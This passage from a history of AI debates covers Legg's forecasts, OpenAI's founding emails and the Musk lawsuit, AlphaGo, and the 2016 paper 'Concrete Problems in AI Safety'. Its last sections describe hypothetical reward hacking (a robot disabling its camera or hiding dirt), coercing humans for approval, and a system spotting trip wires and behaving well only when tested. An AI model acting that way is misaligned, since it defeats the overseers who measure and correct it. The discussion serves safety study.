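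Alexander's account also leaves out the disagreement about whether the machines would be dangerous. LeCun thought that they would lack the motives, and Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that they could improve themselves explosively. They and Bostrom could all agree that "someone should work on it", but a few researchers and an ethics panel would be enough if the sceptics were right and far too little if Bostrom was. Alexander partly recognised this. He wrote that much of the argument depended on whether a sudden takeoff might leave no time to prepare, and complained that he saw little sign that most AI researchers understood that possibility. Brooks does not fit the account at all, since he thought the worry was a waste of time.

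In a self-funded report of January 2016, Eden reached a conclusion similar to Alexander's. He blamed critics for trying to make the whole subject illegitimate, and the press for creating "the illusion of a bitter dispute". He wrote that experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive, but he gave no count to support this, and the positions of Ng, Brooks, Walsh and Selman contradict it. He had spent years organising conference sessions and a book on the singularity, and people who thought the subject worthless were unlikely to take part in either.

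Eden was more perceptive about why the argument made so little progress. Critics could describe every new success as another narrow application of existing methods, while enthusiasts could see it as a step towards general intelligence. Eden wanted a measure that would show whether AI systems were becoming more intelligent overall. Legg and his former supervisor Marcus Hutter had proposed one in 2007. Their measure scores a system on how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. But it relies on a definition of simplicity that no computer program can calculate exactly, and Eden noted that nobody had yet tested the measure in practice.

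## What the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed, 2010 to early 2016

Legg had made that measure of intelligence the centre of his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which he finished in Switzerland in 2008. It scores an agent, meaning a program that acts and receives rewards, as

the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V.

V is the agent's expected reward in one environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate that environment. An environment that needs a 12-bit program therefore counts a quarter as much as one that needs a 10-bit program. Deep Blue would score close to nothing, because it could earn rewards only at chess. Legg ended the thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". He thought that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of prosperity.

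### DeepMind's aim and Legg's dates

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. They meant to build AGI from the start, when most AI researchers still avoided the subject. Hassabis used to tell audiences that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He was chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman (Sen, 2026, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*).

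Hassabis rarely predicted when human-level AI would arrive, but Legg published his predictions. The blogger Al Fin reported an early one in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), and Legg gave two more in 2011.

| Date of forecast | When Legg expected human-level AI |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | About 2025 to 2028, with 90% confidence that it would fall between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, in an interview | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, if no catastrophe intervened |
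| 31 December 2011 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028 |

Legg's reasoning in 2009 began with computing power. He expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no officially ranked supercomputer reached that speed until 2022.

At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, which peaked in 2025 and had an average of 2028. If the curve starts on the day he wrote, this implies a 90% chance of human-level AI by about 2036. In the interview he had given 2050 as the date for a 90% chance. The middle of his forecast hardly moved, but his estimate of how late human-level AI might come changed much more.

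He also predicted that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems that were new to it. Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2019, although DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022. Legg has kept to 2028 for human-level AI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds that by then a system will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, but he expects the full range of human ability, including devising new scientific theories, to take three to six years more.

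In the 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He thought that self-improvement by a machine could be very fast or could prove impossible.

Legg also expected abstract analysis of a human-level machine's safety to be very shaky, because researchers did not know how such a machine would work. Ng later made the same objection and concluded that he should work on something else, but Legg wanted much more money for the subject and thought that some theoretical questions were already worth studying.

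Legg said he worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, and that an arms race could follow.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. As a condition of the sale, the founders required Google to set up an AI ethics board. This unusual demand suggests that their concern was sincere. But Google did not announce who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it had any power. All three founders signed the January 2015 open letter, publicly supporting its cautious position.

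### A laboratory to get there before Google

Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought that an engineered virus was more likely to appear but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology, monitor the groups working on it, and fund those that followed safety rules.

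In the spring of 2015 Altman was also considering building AI. Musk later sued Altman and others, and the lawsuit made many of their private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the 50 or so best researchers, which would hold the technology for the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

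Altman's argument also depends on a premise he did not discuss in the email, that a new competitor would not make the race itself more dangerous. Legg had feared such an arms race in 2011. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if Google builds AGI alone and 10% if a more careful newcomer gets there first. If the newcomer has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both of them hurry, adding five points to each figure, the risk is back at 20%, and if it adds more than that, founding the laboratory has increased the risk.

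By 24 June Altman had a plan for seven to ten people to start work in a spare building, with the mission "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest. Altman was also preparing a letter calling for regulation, but he wanted to hold it back until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

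Musk has said that his own reason for helping to start OpenAI was a quarrel with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports his sworn testimony from 2026. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page, he said, replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk testified that he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on "an open-source nonprofit". No one else's account of the conversation was published with his, and he was describing it in court more than ten years later. Some people did openly support the view he attributed to Page, including Moravec, who had welcomed the prospect of machines displacing people.

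That autumn the founders discussed safeguards, money and a name. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists an October email in which Altman suggested that he and Musk start a safety board, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November Altman planned to have the bylaws require the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

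Altman and Greg Brockman, who was to run the new laboratory day to day, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because he thought a smaller number would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI later wrote in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

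### The announcement of December 2015

Altman, Musk and their colleagues announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, during the NIPS conference in Montreal, where Legg, LeCun and Ng had debated human-level AI the day before. They described it as a non-profit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make money for investors. They wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and hard to imagine how much harm it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They did not mention Google or DeepMind.

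Musk had told Altman by email three days earlier that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

In private, the founders thought much more about DeepMind. On the morning of the announcement, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI, and that its people were "literally cornering people at NIPS". He asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk's main concern was Ilya Sutskever, the co-creator of AlexNet, who worked at Google and was to lead OpenAI's research. In pre-trial testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Sutskever changed his mind several times,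 while Hassabis and Google's co-founders, Page and Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep him.

OpenAI's founding team gave up a lot of money to join. OpenAI first offered them $175,000 a year and raised this to $275,000 the day after the launch. According to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. The team also got shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so they gave up less than the difference in salary. Even so, turning down that much money is better evidence that someone believes in a mission than anything in a press release.

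### Whether to share the research

In interviews around OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman presented openness as a form of safety. They argued that if many people had access to powerful AI, no single person or company could dominate everyone else. Brockman made this argument most clearly in answers he prepared for *Wired* in March 2016, where he wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

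Scott Alexander attacked this idea six days after the announcement, in a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?". He imagined a race between a careful developer and a careless one:

1. Making an AI safe takes extra time, which the careless developer does not spend.
2. If both can use the same published designs, the careless developer finishes first.
3. If the takeoff is fast, the first system to pass human level soon becomes too powerful for any later system to restrain.
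4. Publishing everything therefore favours whoever takes the least care.

Suppose the safety work takes two years. A careful laboratory with a three-year lead can do it and still finish a year ahead. If that laboratory has published all its results, it has no lead, and it finishes two years behind a rival that skips the safety work. Alexander's conclusion depends on the first and third steps. If safe AI is no harder to build than unsafe AI, or if the takeoff lasts decades, many developers may reach similar levels together, and the balance that Brockman described becomes possible. Even then, that balance works only if defending against a hostile AI is about as easy as attacking with one.

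On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's post. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", and he asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments. The copies of the email released in 2024 had Hassabis's name blacked out, but it appears in a copy from the 2026 trial, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

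Hassabis had an interest in the matter, because OpenAI's founders had set it up to compete with him and had just recruited from his parent company. But his objection was serious, and Sutskever accepted much of it. Musk forwarded the email within minutes, and Sutskever answered less than an hour later. He agreed that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware. He thought it would "make sense to start being less open" once AI was nearer. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

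Sutskever's answer works only if someone notices in time that AI is getting close, and a fast takeoff would give the least warning. A laboratory also cannot take back what it has published. But if human-level AI was still many years away, papers from 2016 would give a careless developer little direct help, and OpenAI could use them to attract the people it needed.

The limits on openness were partly public. Brockman warned in his answers for *Wired* that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and the plan for a "second key" predated the launch. But the founders kept the recruitment motive to themselves. A later email suggests that competition continued to affect the policy. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small language model would help discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to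 get funding (quoted in Willison 2026).

### Musk's odds and Sutskever's list

In February 2016, Musk and Sutskever discussed how close AGI was. On 19 February, Musk wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", which did not sound very hard to him. He thought that linking a large number of deep networks was probably a key part of the answer. He also wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year, and that in two to three years it might not pass 50% but would likely pass 10%.

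He did not define a "deep mind" or say whether he meant the chance that DeepMind would have built one by then or the chance that it eventually would. If he meant the first, he put the chance of AGI by 2018 or 2019 above 10%, which is in line with Legg's 10% by 2018 but far higher than most forecasts of the time. The figure was also partly meant to motivate his colleagues, since in the same email he recommended overestimating competitors and asked for "a high sense of urgency".

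Sutskever answered the next morning and was more sober. Solving "concepts" would not be enough, he wrote, because at least four other problems stood in the way:

- unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that nobody has labelled;
- transfer learning, in which it uses what it learned on one task to do another;
- lifetime learning, in which it goes on acquiring new skills throughout its existence;
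- language, at which OpenAI's systems were "doing pretty badly".

He expected significant progress on these problems in the coming years but gave no date for AGI. He wrote, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", and added that computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell. He thought large clusters of machines were well worth buying but mattered less than talented people with powerful ideas.

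Sutskever's list had a lot in common with what critics of deep learning were writing. DeepMind's Atari player could not transfer what it learned in one game to another, and Bengio had said that people underestimated how much science remained. Sutskever differed from the critics mainly in how quickly he thought the problems might be solved. He also ranked ideas above hardware, a ranking he revised in his 2017 emails.

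Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to pay recruits. Musk told him to do whatever it took, since otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman later testified that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis throughout OpenAI's early years. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*.

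### How far to trust the emails

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its non-profit mission. Each side then released emails that helped its case. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and sought more than $150 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, money he said he would give to OpenAI's non-profit.

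The trial began in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and ended on 18 May. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late under a three-year time limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk announced an appeal. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, so the verdict does not settle what the founders promised one another in 2015. Historians have to judge that from the emails.

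The parties' choice of extracts has misled readers at least once. In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email on openness but cut it off just before he mentioned recruitment, so the quotation reads as an argument purely about safety. OpenAI's lawyer later used Musk's "Yup" against him in court.

The dispute over the non-profit shows the same problem. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk had questioned the non-profit structure in November 2015, and printed an email in which he preferred an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it. But Field's list of trial exhibits includes another email from that month, in which Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a US charity). Both emails are genuine, and he seems to have been undecided, so reading only one of them would give the wrong impression.

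Blacked-out text kept readers of the January 2016 exchange from knowing for more than a year that OpenAI's critic was the head of its main rival. OpenAI also blacked out parts of Musk's February email next to his estimate of DeepMind's chances.

The emails still have one great advantage over the testimony because the founders wrote them at the time, with no lawsuit in view. They are good evidence that Altman wanted to beat Google, that Musk feared DeepMind, and that Sutskever never intended to share everything forever. They are weaker evidence of how strongly each man held these beliefs, because Altman needed Musk's money and had reason to appeal to his fears.

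The emails are poor evidence about DeepMind. Apart from a short one by Hassabis, everything in them about the company comes from people trying to outdo it. Nando de Freitas, who had worked at DeepMind and reported to Hassabis, and so was hardly neutral, called most of what OpenAI's founders had written about it "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said that he and his colleagues were just scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. Musk thought Hassabis wanted to rule the world, but nothing in the emails from 2015 and early 2016 shows that he was right.

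### The other large laboratories

DeepMind and OpenAI were the two laboratories whose founders openly aimed to build AGI. Leaders at the other big employers of deep learning researchers had very different opinions.

| Laboratory | When human-level AI might come | How dangerous it might be |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Legg gave even odds by 2028. | Legg ranked it as the century's greatest risk. |
| OpenAI | Sutskever gave no date; Musk thought that DeepMind might succeed within a few years. | Altman thought it probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. |
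| Facebook | LeCun was sure that it would come eventually, but not soon. | LeCun expected machines to lack the motives that make people dangerous. |
| Baidu | Ng spoke of hundreds of years or more. | Ng did not think that work on the danger would be productive yet. |

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was blunter than LeCun. He called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought an AI disaster much less likely than one caused by disease or violence. Machines would remain subservient, he said, "unless we really mess something up". In April 2016 an assistant at the *New York Times* sent Musk's office a selection of Zuckerberg's recent remarks and asked for a response. Musk replied that every powerful technology could do both good and harm, which was why he and his colleagues had created OpenAI.

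In 2016, the leaders of the labs with the most computing power and the best researchers disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, about as widely as the rest of the field did. Self-selection explains part of this disagreement. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away does not start a company to build it, while Facebook and Baidu wanted better products and did not need a research chief who believed in superintelligence. Each leader's opinion also suited his employer. Talk of AGI helped DeepMind and OpenAI recruit ambitious researchers, while Facebook and Baidu had customers to reassure.

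The views of Google Brain, Google's other deep learning group, are the hardest to determine. Sutskever had worked there before joining OpenAI, and in February 2016 OpenAI was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best person there. These moves show that some of Brain's researchers were open to OpenAI's aims, but the group had published no position on superintelligence, and Page, the Google executive in Musk's story, did not work in it.

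In November 2015 the *New Yorker* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, had told Bostrom he did not expect the kind of AI they were discussing before 2070. He was still pessimistic about its effects, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he continued the research, he said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

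## AlphaGo, the first practical safety agenda and the official reports, 2016

When Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year, the company had just announced a program that could beat a professional at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AI researchers had long considered it the hardest classic board game for a computer.

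### How AlphaGo chose a move

In theory, a program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ lines to follow, a number with 360 digits, compared with 124 digits for chess. Deep Blue succeeded at chess by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that people had written, but nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go.

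Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described how DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, reduces the search. A policy network proposes promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. DeepMind built the program in four steps:

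1. It trained the policy network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server. On new positions the network picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.
2. It made a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and changed the weights to make moves from won games more likely. The copy soon beat the original in over 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.
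3. It trained the value network on 30 million more positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. An earlier attempt had used every position from complete human games. Neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so that network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.
4. It combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position.

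At each branch, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average result so far of the lines that begin with that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u is therefore larger for moves with a high P, but shrinks as N grows.

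Suppose the search has tried move A five times and move B once, with an average result of 0.1 for each, and the policy network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3. If u is exactly P ÷ (1 + N), A scores 0.1 + 0.6/6 = 0.2 and B scores 0.1 + 0.3/2 = 0.25, so the search tries B next. It reaches a new position, which the value network rates at 0.4. A much faster and cruder policy also plays the game out once from there and wins, which counts as 1. AlphaGo averages the two numbers to get 0.7, which raises B's average from 0.1 to 0.4. After many thousands of such steps, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

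The search worked better with the original policy network, trained only on human games, than with the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves. AlphaGo therefore still relied on human knowledge of Go.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper on AlphaGo.

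Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest human players, but its match against Fan did not establish this. Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, and the best players in Asia were far stronger. One of them, Lee Sedol of South Korea, had won 18 international titles and predicted that he would lose at most one game. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

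In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that, by its policy network's estimate, a human player had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move and AlphaGo answered it badly. According to Hassabis, the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% after the error, and the estimate fell sharply only about eight moves later. The network had produced a confident but wrong estimate in an unusual position, a weakness that safety researchers would soon include in their list of problems.

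Silver and colleagues wrote that a computer victory over a professional had been "previously thought to be at least a decade away", citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of at least a decade made in 2000 or 2002 is consistent with a victory in 2015, so only the 2014 source, an article in *Wired*, supports the idea that the victory was a surprise. In that article, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten years but added that he did not like making predictions.

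The popular story that AlphaGo proved all the experts wrong is based on a few informal guesses. Those guesses were still too pessimistic by most of a decade, whereas AI's famous failed forecasts had been too optimistic.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with the rules and random play. It has a single network that produces both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. Its training repeats a loop:

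1. In each position, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations. The moves it favours are usually much stronger than the network's own first choice.
2. The program plays a whole game against itself with these moves and records the winner.
3. The learning algorithm changes the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
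4. The improved network guides a stronger search, and the loop begins again.

In symbols, training reduces (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small term that discourages very large weights. Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the list of probabilities from the search, and p is the network's own list.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that used the same basic method with some human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

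The program rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and then came to prefer new ones. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues measured each change separately in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the new design on human games. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training.

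The search also mattered a great deal. Without it, the fully trained program's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the version that had beaten Fan.

### How researchers read the results

DeepMind emphasised that its methods were general. In the first AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues pointed out that people had designed Deep Blue's formula for judging positions by hand, whereas AlphaGo had learned to judge them with general-purpose methods. They hoped that computers could now reach human level in other fields that had seemed intractable. After AlphaGo Zero, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that programs based on reinforcement learning could do much better than those relying on human expertise (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

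Sutton had made a similar argument in Puerto Rico, that computation and data had repeatedly mattered more than human ideas. AlphaGo Zero's results support him on human ideas about Go, but human ideas about how to learn still mattered a lot, since the two changes to the network's design added about 1,200 points.

Yann LeCun, whose laboratory at Facebook had been working on its own Go program, thought the largest part of the problem remained unsolved. Shortly after the Seoul match, he responded on Facebook to a claim that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs, calling it completely wrong. He wrote that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without labels or rewards. He compared intelligence to a cake, with this unsupervised learning as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry, and said that researchers knew how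 to make only the icing and the cherry.

This objection still held after AlphaGo Zero. The program needed no labels from people, but it did need a reward at the end of every game and a perfect simulation in which to play millions of games. The rules of Go provide both, but a robot in a kitchen has neither. AlphaGo Zero also could not learn from as few games as a human champion plays, a harder feat that AI researchers were asked to forecast in a 2016 survey.

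LeCun's opinion was also closer to OpenAI's than it sounds. Ilya Sutskever had worked on AlphaGo before he left Google, and OpenAI soon took up self-play too, but a month before the Seoul match Sutskever sent Musk a list of unsolved problems with unsupervised learning at the top. He and LeCun agreed that this was the missing piece and disagreed mainly about how long it might take to solve.

People who worried about a fast takeoff paid more attention to how fast Go programs had improved. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, had given chess as a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, since chess programs took decades to go from rivalling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Go programs, by contrast, went from strong amateur level to beating Lee in a few years. DeepMind rated the version that beat him 595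 points above the one that had beaten Fan five months earlier, which means it would be expected to win about 97% of games between them.

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about AI takeoff speeds. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, and the program had surpassed them in days without using any of it. Hanson replied that success at one narrow game was weak evidence about AI that could do everything.

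Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. AlphaGo Zero became better only at Go, although its training loop, in which a better network improves the search and a better search improves the network, looks a little like Good's intelligence explosion. Its learning algorithm stayed the same throughout, and DeepMind's researchers had to invent any better one. The results do show that human level need not be a natural stopping point, as Walsh had also argued. In Go, the program passed through the whole range of human ability without slowing down noticeably.

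### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Three months after the Seoul match, six researchers published a list of safety problems that anyone working on machine learning could start on. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It sorted the causes into three groups: the designers may give a system the wrong objective, they may know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, or the system may do harm while learning or because its training was inadequate. The paper derived five problems from these causes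 and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A possible remedy | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Penalise changes to the surroundings | The robot may try to stop other people from changing them too |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | Put a cap on the reward | A robot that sees no mess still collects the reward up to the cap |
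| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item | Learn cheap signs that predict a careful human verdict | The signs may stop matching the verdict |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Let it practise in a simulation | No simulation includes everything |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Have it recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help | It may be very confident when it is wrong |

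Side effects show why the problems are hard even for a simple machine. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point per second. The direct route takes 4 seconds but knocks over a vase, and the route around it takes 6. The robot scores 6 points on the direct route and 4 on the longer one, so it breaks the vase. The designers can subtract 5 points for a broken vase, but then they must also anticipate damage to the sockets, walls, laptops and everything else in the office.

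A general penalty for changing the room would save them the trouble. But if the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it loses points when a colleague moves a chair, so it has a reason to put the chair back. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still solves this problem, but standing still is not always harmless, for example when the robot is halfway through lifting something heavy. Another idea is to penalise the robot for being in a position to do damage, but a crude version would give it a reason to smash the vase at once so that it could not smash it later.

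Reward hacking comes from the difference between what designers want and what they can measure. Suppose they notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans well, so they reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues mentioned a real case in which a program that imitates evolution was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

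The problem of scalable oversight arises because the best way to judge the robot's work would be to spend hours inspecting the office, and nobody can do that after every training run. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot the true verdict only occasionally and letting it learn what predicts a good one. It might find that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide, and that the amount of visible dirt is another that is easier to obtain. Hiding the dirt under a rug would then gain it nothing in the long run, because it would get a bad verdict at the next full inspection.

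"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed small experiments for the problems it described. Researchers could scatter virtual vases around a simulated room, change their positions every time, and test whether a program learns to avoid them without being told to. They could also show an Atari player its score in only 10% of games and measure how much more slowly it learns. Ng had argued that nobody could work productively on the dangers of advanced AI, and Legg had replied in Montreal with a list of topics. The paper added experiments that a graduate student could start the same week.

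### Safety without superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues wrote that there was no need to invoke extreme scenarios such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective, and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Researchers could therefore work on reward hacking without agreeing on when human-level AI would arrive. Those who thought, like Ng, that worrying about superintelligence was premature could do this work because reward hacking wastes engineers' time, while those who agreed with Bostrom could do it because it might one day prevent a catastrophe. The paper brought the two groups together by listing specific tasks, rather than through vague wording as the 2015 open letter had.

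At least two of the six worried about more than cleaning robots. Amodei and Steinhardt had advised Open Philanthropy in 2015, when it was still closely tied to GiveWell. GiveWell reported Steinhardt's warning that as automated systems became more complex, people "may lose the ability to meaningfully understand or intervene" in them. Amodei thought the military and strategic use of advanced AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

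Some of Bostrom's worries appear in the paper in a milder form. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a machine whose reward depends on a person's approval has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get the reward. They also suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose a system trying to cheat, but warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognize them. This possibility is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well because it is being tested.

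Amodei and colleagues expected the five problems to become more important as AI improved, but they could not show that methods for keeping a simulated robot from breaking a vase would also work on a system able to deceive its testers. None of the problems is specifically about such deception, which was central to Bostrom's argument.

The list was still in use eight years later, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) used the cleaning robot to introduce AI safety. It also described a later survey that widened the subject to include monitoring and the setting in which people use a system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases and argued that such frameworks leave out important parts of what goes wrong in practice. Critics had already made a similar objection in the autumn of 2016, when two official reports on AI appeared.

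### Two official judgements

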